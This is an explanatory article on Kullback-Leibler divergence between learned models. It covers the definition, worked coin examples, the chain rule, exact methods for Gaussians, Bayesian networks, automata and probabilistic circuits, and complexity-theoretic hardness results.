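# Kullback-Leibler divergence between learned distributions: why exact computation is hard and when estimates can be trusted

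## What is KL divergence, and what would exact computation require?

Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, also called relative entropy, measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler introduced it in 1951. In machine learning, it gives a single number for the gap between two models, or between a model and a body of data. *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) lists several uses. The best known is in fine-tuning, where developers penalise a language model for drifting away from a reference model, usually the version they started from. The definition fits on one line, but nobody can compute the divergence exactly for most pairs of learned models, so the published figures are estimates.

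### The definition, on two coins

For two distributions p and q over the same outcomes,

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_x p(x)\,\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}.$$

The logarithm of p(x)/q(x) is the log-ratio of the outcome x. The formula weights each log-ratio by the probability of x under p, so KL divergence is the average log-ratio under p. For continuous data, an integral over densities replaces the sum. The result is in nats with natural logarithms and in bits with base-2 logarithms.

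Suppose coin p lands heads 90% of the time and coin q 60%. Heads has log-ratio ln(0.9/0.6) = 0.405 and tails has ln(0.1/0.4) = −1.386, so

KL(p||q) = 0.9 × 0.405 + 0.1 × (−1.386) = 0.226 nats.

The figure can be read as the average evidence, 0.226 nats, that each flip of coin p provides that the coin is p rather than q. Twenty flips provide about 4.5 nats on average, a likelihood ratio of roughly 90 to 1. A single flip can favor q, as tails does here, but the average is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) calls this by its usual name, Gibbs' inequality.

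Swapping the coins changes the divergence to KL(q||p) = 0.311 nats. The average is now over flips of q, which lands tails 40% of the time, and each tail is strong evidence against p. Because the order matters, KL divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense, and a reported value is ambiguous unless the reader knows which distribution came first.

The asymmetry becomes extreme if q is a two-headed coin. Coin p still produces tails one time in ten, but q gives tails probability zero, so the log-ratio for tails is infinite and so is KL(p||q). In the other direction, KL(q||p) is only ln(1/0.9) ≈ 0.105. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) explains that minimising KL from the data to the model therefore forces the model to put some probability everywhere the data can fall.

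The divergence between language models is often infinite because many services sample only from the k most probable next tokens (a token is a word or piece of a word) and set the probability of the rest to zero. Price, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models*, point out that cutting at 20 tokens in one deployment and 30 in another makes the divergence infinite, as does censoring swear words in only one of them. The infinite value is correct by definition, but we can learn very little from it about how differently the two deployments behave.

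### Entropy, cross-entropy and total variation

Splitting the logarithm of the fraction into two gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\Big(-\sum_x p(x)\log q(x)\Big)-\Big(-\sum_x p(x)\log p(x)\Big).$$

The first bracket is the cross-entropy of q relative to p, and the second is the entropy of p. Entropy is the average surprise of someone who knows the true probabilities. Cross-entropy is the average surprise of someone who believes q while p generates the outcomes. For the coins, the difference is 0.551 − 0.325 = 0.226, as before.

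Because of this identity, minimizing a language model's training loss also minimizes the KL divergence from the data to the model. The loss is a cross-entropy, and the entropy of the text does not depend on the model. *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (2026) also uses this equivalence. But the loss alone does not determine the KL divergence, because nobody knows the entropy of human text. A loss of 2 nats per token is as consistent with a KL divergence of 0.1 nats per token as with one of 1.

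Entropy and mutual information can both be expressed using KL divergence. If u is the uniform distribution over N outcomes, then KL(p||u) equals log N minus the entropy of p, so entropy measures how close p is to uniform. Mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another, is the KL divergence from their joint distribution to the distribution they would have if they were independent. It is ln 2, or 0.693 nats, for two fair coins that always land alike, and zero for unrelated coins.

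A number of nats is hard to picture, and total variation distance is easier. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that p and q give to any one event. For the two coins it is 0.3, the gap in the chance of heads. Pinsker's inequality connects the two quantities. In the form that *Exponential Sampling Lower Bounds for Polynomial Sources* (2026) gives, with KL in nats,

$$\mathrm{TV}(p,q)\le\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)/2}.$$

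The coins narrowly satisfy the inequality, with 0.3 on the left and 0.336 on the right. A small KL divergence thus guarantees that the probability of any event, including passing a pass-or-fail test of the output, differs little between the two distributions. A small total variation does not guarantee a small KL divergence, since the two-headed coin is at total variation 0.1 from p but at infinite KL divergence. Once KL reaches 2 nats, the right-hand side is at least 1, and the bound is uninformative because total variation never exceeds 1.

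### The chain rule, and the size of the sum

An autoregressive model generates a sequence one token at a time and reports the probability of every possible next token given the prefix, meaning the tokens so far. Nearly all large language models work this way. The probability of a whole sequence is the product of its next-token probabilities, so the log-ratio of the sequence is the sum of the log-ratios of its tokens. Averaging that sum under p gives the chain rule, which *Chaining Meets Chain Rule* (2019) writes for a general pair of variables and which for sequences becomes

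$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_{t}\sum_{x_{<t}}p(x_{<t})\;\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot\,|\,x_{<t})\,\|\,q(\cdot\,|\,x_{<t})\big).$$

Here x with the subscript <t is the prefix before position t. The total divergence is the sum, over every prefix, of the divergence between the two next-token distributions, with each term weighted by the probability that p produces that prefix.

The divergence at each prefix must be weighted by that prefix's probability under p. Suppose the first flip follows the two coins above. After heads, both models agree about the second flip, but after tails, p gives heads a 50% chance and q gives it 1%. The divergence at the prefix "tails" is 1.614 nats. This prefix has probability 0.1 under p, so it contributes 0.161, and adding the first flip's divergence gives a total of 0.388. Drawing the prefixes from q instead would give "tails" four times the weight and a total of 0.872,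 which is not the KL divergence in either direction.

Price and colleagues regard the chain rule as the main reason practitioners report KL, since total variation has no such decomposition. The chain rule also means that KL grows with sequence length. A seemingly negligible but steady 0.02 nats per token adds up to 2 nats after 100 tokens, at which point Pinsker's inequality no longer constrains total variation.

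The chain rule does not make the sum short. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 strings of length 100. A machine that had scored 10^18 strings a second since the Big Bang would have covered fewer than 10^36 of them. Grouping by prefix barely helps, because each prefix needs only 50,000 terms but there are still some 10^465 prefixes of length 99. Real cases are larger. For example, the Qwen models have 151,643 tokens, which gives about 10^518 strings of length 100. With no cap on length, the set of strings is infinite. These counts are for one prompt, and Amini and colleagues note that researchers usually report an average over a collection of prompts.

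### Four kinds of access

How much anyone can do about the sum depends on what the two models let an outsider compute.

| Access | What one can obtain | Usual cases |
|---|---|---|
| Full structure | A description that permits algebra on the whole distribution | Gaussians, some probabilistic circuits |
| Samples with exact probabilities | Random outputs, and the probability of any given output | Autoregressive language models, normalizing flows |
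| Samples with bounds | Random outputs, and a lower limit on the log-probability of any given output | Variational autoencoders, diffusion models |
| Samples alone | Random outputs | GANs, text-only services, real-world data |

If the full structure of both distributions is known, the sum or integral reduces to a formula for some families, such as two Gaussians. Someone with a language model's weights literally has its full structure, but nobody knows how to get the value of the sum from billions of weights, so in practice they work with samples and their probabilities.

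The rest of the classification depends on how each kind of model makes its probabilities add up to one. Goodfellow (2017) gave an early version of this classification in *NIPS 2016 Tutorial*, and Lai and colleagues use much the same one. An autoregressive model normalises each next-token distribution separately, so their product is already normalised. A normalizing flow turns simple random noise into data through an invertible function, so the change-of-variables formula from calculus gives the exact density of any point.

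A variational autoencoder also starts from noise, but many different noise values could have produced the same image, so the image's probability is an intractable integral over all of them. Training instead uses a lower bound on the log-probability, called the evidence lower bound (ELBO). The gap between the bound and the true log-probability is itself a KL divergence, between the model's approximate distribution over the noise values that could have produced the image and the exact distribution. Diffusion models, which turn noise into data through many small denoising steps, train on the same type of bound.

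Such lower bounds complicate KL estimation because the log-ratio subtracts one log-probability from another. If we use a lower bound only for log q(x), every log-ratio is too large, and the average is an upper bound on KL(p||q). If we use one only for log p(x), the average is a lower bound. If we use bounds for both, the errors have opposite signs, and the average can be above or below the true value.

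A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains a generator against a second network that learns to distinguish the generator's output from real data. The generator turns noise into an image without computing the image's probability, and its output distribution may not have a density.

The category can also depend on a user's access to the model. If a service returns only text, its users can only sample from the language model, regardless of what its owner can compute. Even when a service returns probabilities, they may vary for the same input. When Price and colleagues repeatedly sent the same prefix to five Qwen models, the returned probabilities varied with the software kernel and with the other requests in the batch.

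### The vocabulary of estimation

When the sum can't be computed exactly, a Monte Carlo estimate can replace it, made by drawing M outcomes from p and averaging their log-ratios. John Schulman calls this log-ratio k1, the simplest of his three per-sample estimators. An estimator's bias is the difference between its average result over many repetitions and the true value. Its variance measures how widely the results scatter around their average, and its standard error is the square root of the variance. The average log-ratio is unbiased, and its variance is proportional to 1/M, so cutting the standard error by a factor of ten takes a hundred times as many samples.

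For the coins, an estimate from 100 flips has a standard error of 0.054, and the true value is 0.226. With ten flips, about 7% of estimates are negative, even though KL divergence can never be negative.

Additive error is the distance between an estimate and the true value, and relative error is that distance as a fraction of the true value. An estimate of 0.276 for the coins has an additive error of 0.05 and a relative error of 22%. If the true value were 0.001, the same additive error would be a relative error of 5,000%, so a useful bound on one kind of error can fail to give a useful bound on the other.

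### What "hard" means

The number of terms in a sum, even 10^470, does not prove that the sum is hard to compute. A hundred independent coins have 2^100 possible sequences, but the KL divergence between two such sets of coins takes only a hundred small calculations, because each flip does not depend on the earlier ones. Bhattacharyya, Gayen and Meel (2024) proved in *Total Variation Distance for Product Distributions is #P-Complete* that computing the exact total variation distance between the same distributions is as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula. Difficulty therefore depends on both the quantity and the family of models, and complexity theory helps distinguish the easy cases from the hard ones.

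An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of its input, which here is the description of the two models. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which a computer can check a proposed proof of "yes" in polynomial time, such as whether a formula has a satisfying assignment. #P (pronounced "sharp P") is the class of corresponding counting questions, such as how many satisfying assignments the formula has. PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer using a polynomial amount of memory, with no limit on time. A problem is hard for a class if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in the class, and complete if it also belongs to the class. Counting solutions also shows whether any exist, so #P-hard problems are at least as hard as those in NP.

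Approximation is a separate question from exact computation. *On Approximating Total Variation Distance* (Bhattacharyya, Meel and colleagues, 2022) gives a polynomial-time method for approximating the total variation distance between two sets of independent coins to any chosen relative error, when all the coins in one set are fair. It also proves that this kind of approximation is NP-hard for Bayesian networks, where variables can depend on one another.

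All hardness results of this sort concern worst cases. They rule out a single algorithm that is fast on all pairs of models in a family, but many pairs are still easy, such as any model and an exact copy of itself. The results are also conditional, because nobody has proved that NP contains problems without polynomial-time algorithms. The News International's *AI and P vs NP problem* (2026) still described the question as unsolved at the end of November 2026.

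Conjectures about hardness sometimes fail. In October 2026, Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, refuted two standard ones with an algorithm that Anthropic's model Claude discovered. One conjecture held that finding three numbers in a list of n that sum to zero takes about n² steps; the new method takes n^1.9992. Fischer (2026), in *Beyond 3SUM-Hardness for Geometric Problems*, called the many lower bounds based on the two conjectures "vacuous", although the reductions behind them remain correct. Those conjectures concerned the exact exponent for problems that already had polynomial-time algorithms, and the new method does not speed up the satisfiability of general formulas, so the case for #P-hardness is unchanged. A proof that P equals NP would make approximate counting easy, but it is not known to make exact counting easy.

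## For which models can KL be computed exactly?

Let p be the distribution of 100 independent flips of a fair coin, and q the same for a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. For a single flip, KL(p||q) is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.6) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.4) = 0.0204 nats. Because the flips are independent, their KL divergences add, and the total is 100 × 0.0204 = 2.04 nats.

Exact methods for richer models need the same two conditions. The log-ratio has to break into a sum of terms that each involve only a few variables, and the average of each term under p has to be easy to compute. The log-ratio between Gaussian mixtures doesn't break up this way, and in densely connected Bayesian networks the averages are hard to compute.

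### Gaussians, and why mixtures are different

The logarithm of a Gaussian density is a quadratic function of x, so its average under p depends only on p's mean and variance. For one variable, with means μ and standard deviations σ, the integral reduces to

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\ln\frac{\sigma_q}{\sigma_p}+\frac{\sigma_p^2+(\mu_p-\mu_q)^2}{2\sigma_q^2}-\frac12.$$

If the means are equal, the divergence from a Gaussian with standard deviation 1 to one with standard deviation 2 is 0.318 nats. In the other direction it is 0.807. For N variables, covariance matrices Σ take the place of the variances:

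$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\tfrac12\Big[\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_q^{-1}\Sigma_p)+(\mu_q-\mu_p)^{T}\Sigma_q^{-1}(\mu_q-\mu_p)-N+\ln\frac{\det\Sigma_q}{\det\Sigma_p}\Big].$$

Computation time grows with the cube of N, which is manageable for thousands of variables. Scutari (2023), in *Entropy and the Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Bayesian Networks*, calculates a KL of 230.08 nats for a pair of four-variable Gaussian models, of which 204 come from the difference in means. The reduction from cubic to quadratic time described in the paper's abstract applies only to an approximation, which replaces the trace, the first term in the bracket, with the geometric mean of a lower and an upper bound. In the example, the bounds are 5.3 and 337.2, their geometric mean is 42.2, and the true trace is 57.1. The approximate KL would be 222.6 nats, only 3% too low, because most of the KL comes from the difference in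 means. If the means were equal, the approximation would give 18.5 nats instead of 25.9.

A Gaussian mixture picks one of several Gaussians at random and draws x from it, without recording which one it picked. Its density is a weighted sum of Gaussian densities, and the logarithm of a sum does not split into a sum of logarithms. For an equal mixture of two Gaussians with means −2 and 2 and standard deviation 1, the log-density is

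$$\log p(x)=-\frac{x^2}{2}+\ln\cosh(2x)+\text{constant}.$$

The first term is easy to average, but the average of the ln cosh term has no comparable formula. Nielsen and Sun (2016) state in *Guaranteed bounds on the Kullback-Leibler divergence of univariate mixtures* that the KL divergence of mixtures has no closed form.

For one variable, numerical integration on a fine grid can compute the divergence to as many digits as needed. But in ten dimensions, a grid with 1,000 points per axis has 10^30 points, too many to evaluate. Researchers therefore use approximations, and Scutari cites Hershey and Olsen's review of the scalable ones. Nielsen and Sun instead construct guaranteed lower and upper bounds for mixtures in one variable. *Lower and upper bounds for approximation of the Kullback-Leibler divergence* (Durrieu, Thiran and Kelly, 2012) gives bounds for Gaussian mixtures and applies them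 to comparing models of speakers' voices.

If two Gaussian mixtures have the same number of components, we can get a simple upper bound on their divergence by pairing the components and treating the hidden label as part of the outcome. The chain rule then gives the divergence between the weights plus the weighted average of the divergences between paired Gaussians, all in closed form. This is an upper bound because dropping the label can't increase the divergence. The bound can be very loose. If q is the mixture above with its two components listed in the opposite order, the true divergence is zero, but pairing the components in the order listed gives a bound of 8 nats.

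### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network specifies, for each variable, a distribution conditional on a few other variables called its parents. The probability of a complete outcome is the product of these conditional probabilities, so the log-ratio is always a sum of terms that each involve only a few variables, and the hard part of computing the KL is averaging those terms.

If p and q have the same parents for every variable, KL is a sum of one term per variable, weighted by how often p produces each setting of the parents. Usually the parents differ. Then the term for a variable requires the joint probability, under p, of that variable and its parents in q, and p may have no table for that group. Scutari's procedure for discrete networks, which follows earlier work by Moral and colleagues, has four steps:

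1. Convert p into a junction tree, which arranges its variables in overlapping clusters called cliques.
2. Compute the entropy of p from the tree.
3. For each variable, use the tree to find p's joint distribution over that variable and its parents in q.
4. Average q's log-probabilities under those joint distributions to get the cross-entropy, and subtract the entropy.

In Scutari's four-variable example the cross-entropy is 3.127 nats and the entropy 2.440, so the divergence is 0.687.

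The computation required grows exponentially with the size of the largest clique. If every variable has four values, a clique of 5 variables needs a table of 1,024 entries, and a clique of 20 needs about 10^12. The third step also requires a separate inference pass for each setting of each variable's parents in q. Moral and colleagues reduce the number of passes by caching results, but the exponential growth remains.

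This is why the method doesn't help with language models. Peharz (2026) notes in *Probabilistic Circuits as Reasoning Machines in Artificial Intelligence (Part I)* that a deep autoregressive model is a fully connected Bayesian network, in which every token has all the earlier tokens as parents. Its junction tree is a single clique containing the whole sequence. With 50,000 possible tokens and 100 positions, the clique's table has 10^470 entries, as many as the original sum has terms.

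Scutari also handles networks that mix discrete and continuous variables, where the continuous ones are jointly Gaussian given the discrete ones. The continuous part of such a network is a Gaussian mixture, but the KL divergence is still an exact finite sum because the label is an observed variable here, so the log-density never contains a sum over labels. In one example with three binary discrete variables, the discrete part contributes 0.577 nats. The continuous part contributes 4.879, a weighted average of Gaussian divergences over the eight discrete settings, for a total of 5.456. One of the three variables has no influence on the Gaussians in either network, so the eight settings require only four distinct Gaussian calculations.

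### Automata and strings of any length

Some models of text allow KL to be computed exactly even though they have infinitely many possible outputs. A probabilistic automaton has a finite set of states, and each transition between states emits a symbol and has a probability. The probability of a path is the product of its transition probabilities. An automaton is unambiguous if at most one path produces each string, so the log-probability of a string is the sum of the log-probabilities of the transitions on its path.

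In *Efficient Computation of the Relative Entropy of Probabilistic Automata*, Cortes, Mohri and colleagues compute the KL divergence between two unambiguous automata by solving a path problem on a graph. They first intersect the automata. Each state of the intersection is a pair of states, one from each automaton, and a transition exists wherever both automata can emit the same symbol. A path through the intersection therefore follows one string through both automata at once.

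Each transition then carries a pair of numbers instead of one. If the first model gives it probability w and the second gives it v, the pair is (w, w log v). Two rules combine the pairs:

$$(x_1,y_1)\oplus(x_2,y_2)=(x_1+x_2,\;y_1+y_2)$$

$$(x_1,y_1)\otimes(x_2,y_2)=(x_1x_2,\;x_1y_2+x_2y_1)$$

This system is called the entropy semiring. Along a path, the ⊗ rule multiplies the probabilities and adds the logarithms, so the path for string x ends with the pair (p(x), p(x) log q(x)). The ⊕ rule adds these pairs over all paths, giving 1 and the sum of p(x) log q(x). A second run with log p in place of log q gives the sum of p(x) log p(x), and subtracting the first sum from this one gives KL(p||q).

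Adding up all paths has the same algebraic form as finding the shortest route through a road network, which means adding lengths along each route and taking the minimum over routes. Here ⊗ replaces the addition and ⊕ replaces the minimum, so known graph algorithms apply. A loop allows infinitely many paths, but repeated trips around it form a geometric series with a closed-form sum. For a loop with pair (x, y) and x below 1, the total over any number of trips is (1/(1−x), y/(1−x)²).

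For example, suppose that at each step p emits the letter "a" with probability 0.9 and stops with probability 0.1, while q uses 0.6 and 0.4. Carrying the log-ratio is quicker here because it does both runs at once. The loop has the pair (0.9, 0.9 × 0.405) = (0.9, 0.365), which the formula turns into (10, 36.5). The stop has the pair (0.1, −0.139). Combining them with ⊗ gives (1, 2.26), so the divergence over infinitely many strings is 2.26 nats. This agrees with the coin example in the previous section, where each flip contributed 0.226 nats, since p makes ten such choices on average.

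The exact algorithm takes time proportional to the cube of the number of states in the intersection, and memory proportional to the square. Cortes and colleagues note that 100,000 states would require a matrix with 10 billion entries. If the intersection has no loops, a simpler exact algorithm takes time proportional to the number of states and transitions. For intersections with loops, they also give an approximate algorithm that updates states one at a time and ignores changes below a chosen threshold. They tested it on a bigram model, which predicts each word from the previous one, and a trigram model, which uses the previous two. Both were trained on a large corpus, and their automata had about 200,000 and 400,000 transitions, respectively. On a single 2 GHz processor, the computation took 3 seconds, or 2 seconds with a better order of updates.

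These models are tractable because many prefixes lead to the same state. A trigram model, for example, treats all prefixes that end in the same two words alike. A transformer, the usual architecture of large language models, can give a different next-token distribution for every prefix in its context window, so its prefixes can't be grouped this way.

Unambiguity also matters, because a hidden Markov model can produce the same string through many sequences of hidden states. The string's probability is the sum over all of them. The KL divergence then contains the log of a sum, as it does for a Gaussian mixture, so adding up the pairs no longer gives the right value.

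### Probabilistic circuits

Many of these models, including hidden Markov models and Bayesian networks with small cliques, can be written as probabilistic circuits. A circuit computes the probability of an outcome by feeding simple distributions over a few variables into a network of weighted sums and products. A sum represents a mixture, and a product combines independent parts. A Gaussian mixture, for example, is a circuit with one sum and Gaussian inputs. Vergari, Choi and colleagues show in *A Compositional Atlas of Tractable Circuit Operations for Probabilistic Inference* which structural properties make which calculations tractable, meaning computable in polynomial time. Four properties matter for KL.

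| Property | Requirement | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothness | All inputs of a sum cover the same variables | Lets a sum be integrated branch by branch |
| Decomposability | The inputs of a product cover separate variables | Turns one large integral into several small ones |
| Determinism | For any complete outcome, at most one input of each sum is nonzero | Lets the logarithm pass through sums |
| Compatibility | Two circuits split the same groups of variables in the same way | Lets one circuit be multiplied by another |

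The logarithm of a product is always a sum, so products cause no trouble. At a sum, determinism guarantees that only one branch is active for a given outcome. Writing θ for the weights and 1[·] for an indicator that equals 1 when its condition holds and 0 otherwise, on any outcome with positive probability

$$\log\sum_i\theta_i\,p_i(x)=\sum_i \mathbf{1}[p_i(x)>0]\,\big(\log\theta_i+\log p_i(x)\big),$$

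where inactive branches count as zero. The logarithm of a deterministic circuit is therefore another circuit, only a few times larger. Without determinism, Vergari and colleagues prove that building this logarithm as a decomposable circuit is #P-hard.

The pair of dependent coin flips in the previous section is a deterministic circuit. Its top sum has one branch for when the first flip lands heads and one for when it lands tails, so each outcome activates a single branch. If we discard the first flip, both branches can produce the same outcome, so the circuit is no longer deterministic.

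The circuits must be compatible because KL sums the product of p and a logarithm. Suppose p's circuit separates variables 1 and 2 from variable 3, while q's separates variable 1 from variables 2 and 3. The logarithm of q then has terms that involve variables 2 and 3 together, but p's circuit keeps those variables in different branches, so the product no longer breaks into small independent pieces. When both circuits split their variables the same way, the product can be built from one pair of matching parts at a time.

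Vergari and colleagues prove that KL between two circuits can be computed exactly in polynomial time if both are deterministic and they are compatible. The running time is at most proportional to the product of the two circuit sizes, but it was much lower in their tests because most pairs of branches never overlap. They learned circuits from standard datasets and listed times for seven of them. On six, the KL computation took between 0.3 and 4 seconds. On the seventh, a DNA dataset, it took 65 seconds and produced a circuit with more than 3 million edges. An older algorithm written specifically for KL was faster on the six but took 220 seconds on the DNA data.

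The conditions are sufficient but not always necessary. *A Compositional Atlas for Algebraic Circuits* (Wang, Van den Broeck and colleagues, 2024) notes that some incompatible circuits can be efficiently rearranged to be compatible, and that a deterministic circuit can be multiplied by itself even if it lacks the usual structure.

When the models can't be made deterministic, another option is to measure something other than KL. Vergari and colleagues show that computing the squared difference between two distributions requires only compatibility, since it contains no logarithm. Ciotinga and Choi (2024), in *Optimal Transport for Probabilistic Circuits*, define a distance based on how much probability must move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other, which also requires only compatibility. Neither measure can replace KL, but both can be computed exactly in some cases where KL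 cannot.

### The price of tractability

For two models outside these families, computing the KL divergence between tractable approximations can give a very different answer, even if the approximations are very close. In the previous section, KL(p||q) was infinite for the 90% coin p and the two-headed coin q. Replacing q with a coin that lands tails once in a million flips changes each probability by only 0.000001, but the divergence falls to 1.06 nats.

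Finding a close replacement can itself be intractable. *On the Hardness of Approximating Distributions with Probabilistic Circuits* (Leland and Choi, 2025) proves that it is NP-hard to construct an approximation that is within total variation distance 1/4 of an arbitrary distribution and allows fast computation of marginals (the probabilities of events that involve only some of the variables). The result also covers KL, because by Pinsker's inequality a model within 1/8 of a nat in KL would be within that distance.

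The proof starts from any logical formula f and adds one extra variable Y. The target distribution is uniform over the solutions of f, each with Y = 1, and one other outcome with Y = 0. Y is therefore never 1 if f has no solutions, and is 1 at least half the time if f has any. These cases remain distinguishable in any approximation within distance 1/4, so reading off its probability for Y = 1 would reveal whether f has a solution. An efficient way to construct the approximation would therefore solve every problem in NP efficiently.

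*On the Approximation Complexity of Matrix Product Operator (MPO) Born Machines* (Li, Tao and colleagues, 2026) extends the argument to continuous distributions, again for any KL error below 1/8. The hardness result applies to every model that allows fast marginals, including MPO Born machines, which store a distribution as a chain of small arrays of numbers.

Neither proof shows whether a language model has a close tractable substitute, because language models are easy to sample from. The targets in both proofs are easy to score up to an unknown constant, but there is no efficient way to sample from them in general. If there were, a few dozen samples would almost certainly show whether Y is ever 1, and therefore whether the formula has a solution.

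A second theorem by Leland and Choi bears more directly on KL because it concerns determinism, the property that makes KL tractable. They construct distributions over an n-by-n grid of binary variables that have a decomposable circuit of size proportional to n². Any such circuit that is also deterministic must have size exponential in n, even if it only approximates the distribution to within a total variation distance of just under 1/16. This result doesn't depend on whether P equals NP.

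These are worst cases, and more regular distributions can be much easier to approximate. Li and colleagues prove that compact chain models exist for some continuous targets, under technical conditions that hold most naturally when each variable interacts only with its neighbours in a line. Their bound on the KL error has two parts. Enlarging the model can make the first as small as desired but does not shrink the second, which depends on how well the chosen building blocks suit the target. Peharz, whose own research is on circuits, argues that the theoretical limits on circuit size are not conclusive in practice, since tractable models often compete well with intractable ones.

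## How hard is exact computation in general?

Computing the KL divergence between two models can amount to solving a hard counting problem, even when both models are short to write down, easy to sample and easy to score. For example, let F be a logical formula over n true-or-false variables. Both models first output n random bits x, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and then a bit b. Under q, b is 1 with probability 1/4 regardless of x. Under p, b is 1 with probability 3/4 if x satisfies F and 1/4 if it doesn't.

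The two models differ only in the last bit, and only after a prefix that satisfies F. Each such prefix has probability 1/2^n, and the divergence there is 0.75 ln 3 − 0.25 ln 3 = 0.549 nats. By the chain rule,

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=0.549\times\frac{\text{number of solutions of }F}{2^n}.$$

For example, four of the eight settings of three variables satisfy "(x₁ or x₂) and (not x₁ or x₃)", so the divergence is 0.275 nats.

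A small neural network can represent p. Suppose F is a list of clauses, each joining a few variables with "or". A ReLU unit outputs its input when the input is positive and 0 otherwise, so one unit per clause can output 1 when the clause fails and 0 when it holds. One more unit can output 1 when no clause fails and 0 otherwise. Multiplying that output by 2 ln 3 and subtracting ln 3 gives the log-odds of b. Computing each next-token probability takes a few additions.

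Multiplying the exact KL by 2^n/0.549 gives the number of solutions, so exact computation is #P-hard. The KL only needs to be accurate enough for this product to round to the correct whole number, which for 100 variables means an error below about 2 × 10^−31.

Approximating the KL divergence to within any relative error is NP-hard. The divergence is zero if F has no solutions and positive otherwise, so an estimate with a guaranteed relative error must be zero exactly when F has no solutions. Even an algorithm allowed to be wrong by a factor of a million could still be used to decide whether F has a solution.

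Estimating the KL to within a small additive error, by contrast, is easy. The log-ratio of any outcome is 0, 1.099 or −1.099, so an average over 10,000 samples has a standard error of at most 0.011, however large n is. (The next section gives the general bound for bounded log-ratios.) If F has a single solution among 2^100 settings, the KL is 4 × 10^−31 and the sampled estimate will almost certainly be exactly 0, which has negligible additive error but does not reflect the only difference between the models.

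Even a small additive error is hard to guarantee if the log-ratios can be huge. We can change q so that the log-odds of b = 1 after a solution of F are −2^n, a number that takes only n + 1 binary digits to write. The KL is then about 0.75 times the number of solutions, so an estimate within 0.3 nats would be enough to tell whether F has any. If q instead never outputs b = 1 after a solution, the KL is infinite whenever F has one, so even deciding whether the divergence is finite is NP-hard.

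### Circuits

Vergari and colleagues' conditions for computing KL between probabilistic circuits were compatibility and determinism. Their hardness proofs show what happens without each of them.

The proof that compatibility is needed starts from a formula with n variables and m clauses of three variables each, and gives every clause its own copy of every variable. One circuit checks that all copies of each variable agree, and the other checks that every clause holds on its own copies. The circuits are incompatible because the first groups the copies by variable and the second groups them by clause. Both are deterministic, and the outcomes that pass each check are easy to count separately, since 2^n outcomes pass the agreement check and each clause allows seven of the eight settings of its variables. An outcome that passes both checks is a solution of the original formula, so summing the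 product of the two circuits counts the solutions.

Vergari and colleagues define KL as a sum over only the outcomes to which both models give positive probability. To apply the encoding to this restricted KL, let p be uniform over the outcomes that pass the agreement check and q uniform over those that pass the clause check. The log-ratio is then the same known, nonzero number at every shared outcome, so the restricted KL is that number times the fraction of settings that satisfy the formula. Computing it is therefore #P-hard, even though both circuits are deterministic.

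The restricted sum can also differ sharply from the usual KL. For the 90% coin and the two-headed coin, the restricted sum is 0.9 ln 0.9 ≈ −0.095 nats, while the usual KL is infinite. A user of such an algorithm needs to check separately that q can produce everything p can.

For determinism, Vergari and colleagues use a different counting problem: in how many ways can a list of whole numbers be split into two groups with the same total? Let u be n fair coins, one for each number on the list. An outcome of the coins puts each number in one of two groups, and flipping every coin over swaps the groups. The proof constructs two distributions, proportional to 2 + e^{−w(x)} and 1 + e^{−w(x)}, where w(x) is a constant plus a weighted sum of the coins. The difference between their log-values is

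$$\log_2\frac{2+e^{-w(x)}}{1+e^{-w(x)}}.$$

With these weights, the sum of this difference over an outcome and its reverse is almost exactly 1 if the groups have different totals, and almost exactly 0 if the totals match. For example, the list 1, 2, 3 has four possible splits, and only {1, 2} against {3} is balanced, so the sum over all outcomes is about 3. Subtracting that sum from 4 gives about 1, the number of balanced splits. The sum of each distribution's log-values can be computed from the KL from u to that distribution, so two exact KL values are enough to count the balanced splits of any list, a #P-hard problem.

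Each of the two distributions is a mixture of n fair coins and n independent biased coins. The KL is easy when q is a single set of independent coins, but adding one more component makes the exact problem #P-hard. (The biases are extreme, so the description of q is short only if it stores them as log-odds.)

Although the exact divergence between two such mixtures is hard to compute, it is easy to check whether it is zero, unlike in the example with the formula F. The divergence is zero exactly when the mixtures are identical, and *Computational Explorations of Total Variation Distance* (Bhattacharyya, Gayen and colleagues, 2024) gives a polynomial-time test for this for mixtures of k product distributions. The test compares the two mixtures on prefixes of increasing length. It keeps at most 2k prefixes of each length, because the equations for all the others are linear combinations of the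 equations for those.

### Automata and recurrent networks

For models that generate strings of any length, deciding whether the KL is finite can be harder still. Cortes and colleagues' entropy semiring algorithm works on unambiguous automata. For ambiguous automata, which may have several paths for the same string, they show that computing KL is at least as hard as deciding whether such an automaton accepts every string.

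In outline, let q be the given automaton with a positive probability on every transition, so that it generates exactly the strings the automaton accepts. Let p be a model that can generate any string, for example by stopping with probability 1/2 at each step and otherwise adding a random letter. If the automaton rejects even one string, p can generate a string that q can't, so KL(p||q) is infinite. If the automaton accepts every string, the probability of a string under q falls at most exponentially with its length, so the log-ratio of p to q grows at most linearly with length. The average length under p is finite, so KL(p||q) is finite. Deciding whether an automaton accepts every string is PSPACE-complete, so deciding whether the KL is finite is PSPACE-hard.

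Cortes and colleagues describe computing the KL for arbitrary automata as PSPACE-complete, but the reduction establishes only that computing its value is PSPACE-hard. Completeness also requires an algorithm that needs only polynomial memory. Such an algorithm exists for deciding whether the KL is finite, which amounts to checking that q can produce every string that p can. A program can search for a counterexample while storing only the set of states each automaton could be in. The reduction provides no such algorithm for the value of the KL. Cortes and colleagues also conjecture that the general problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm solves it. This would rule out completeness, because an undecidable problem cannot be in PSPACE.

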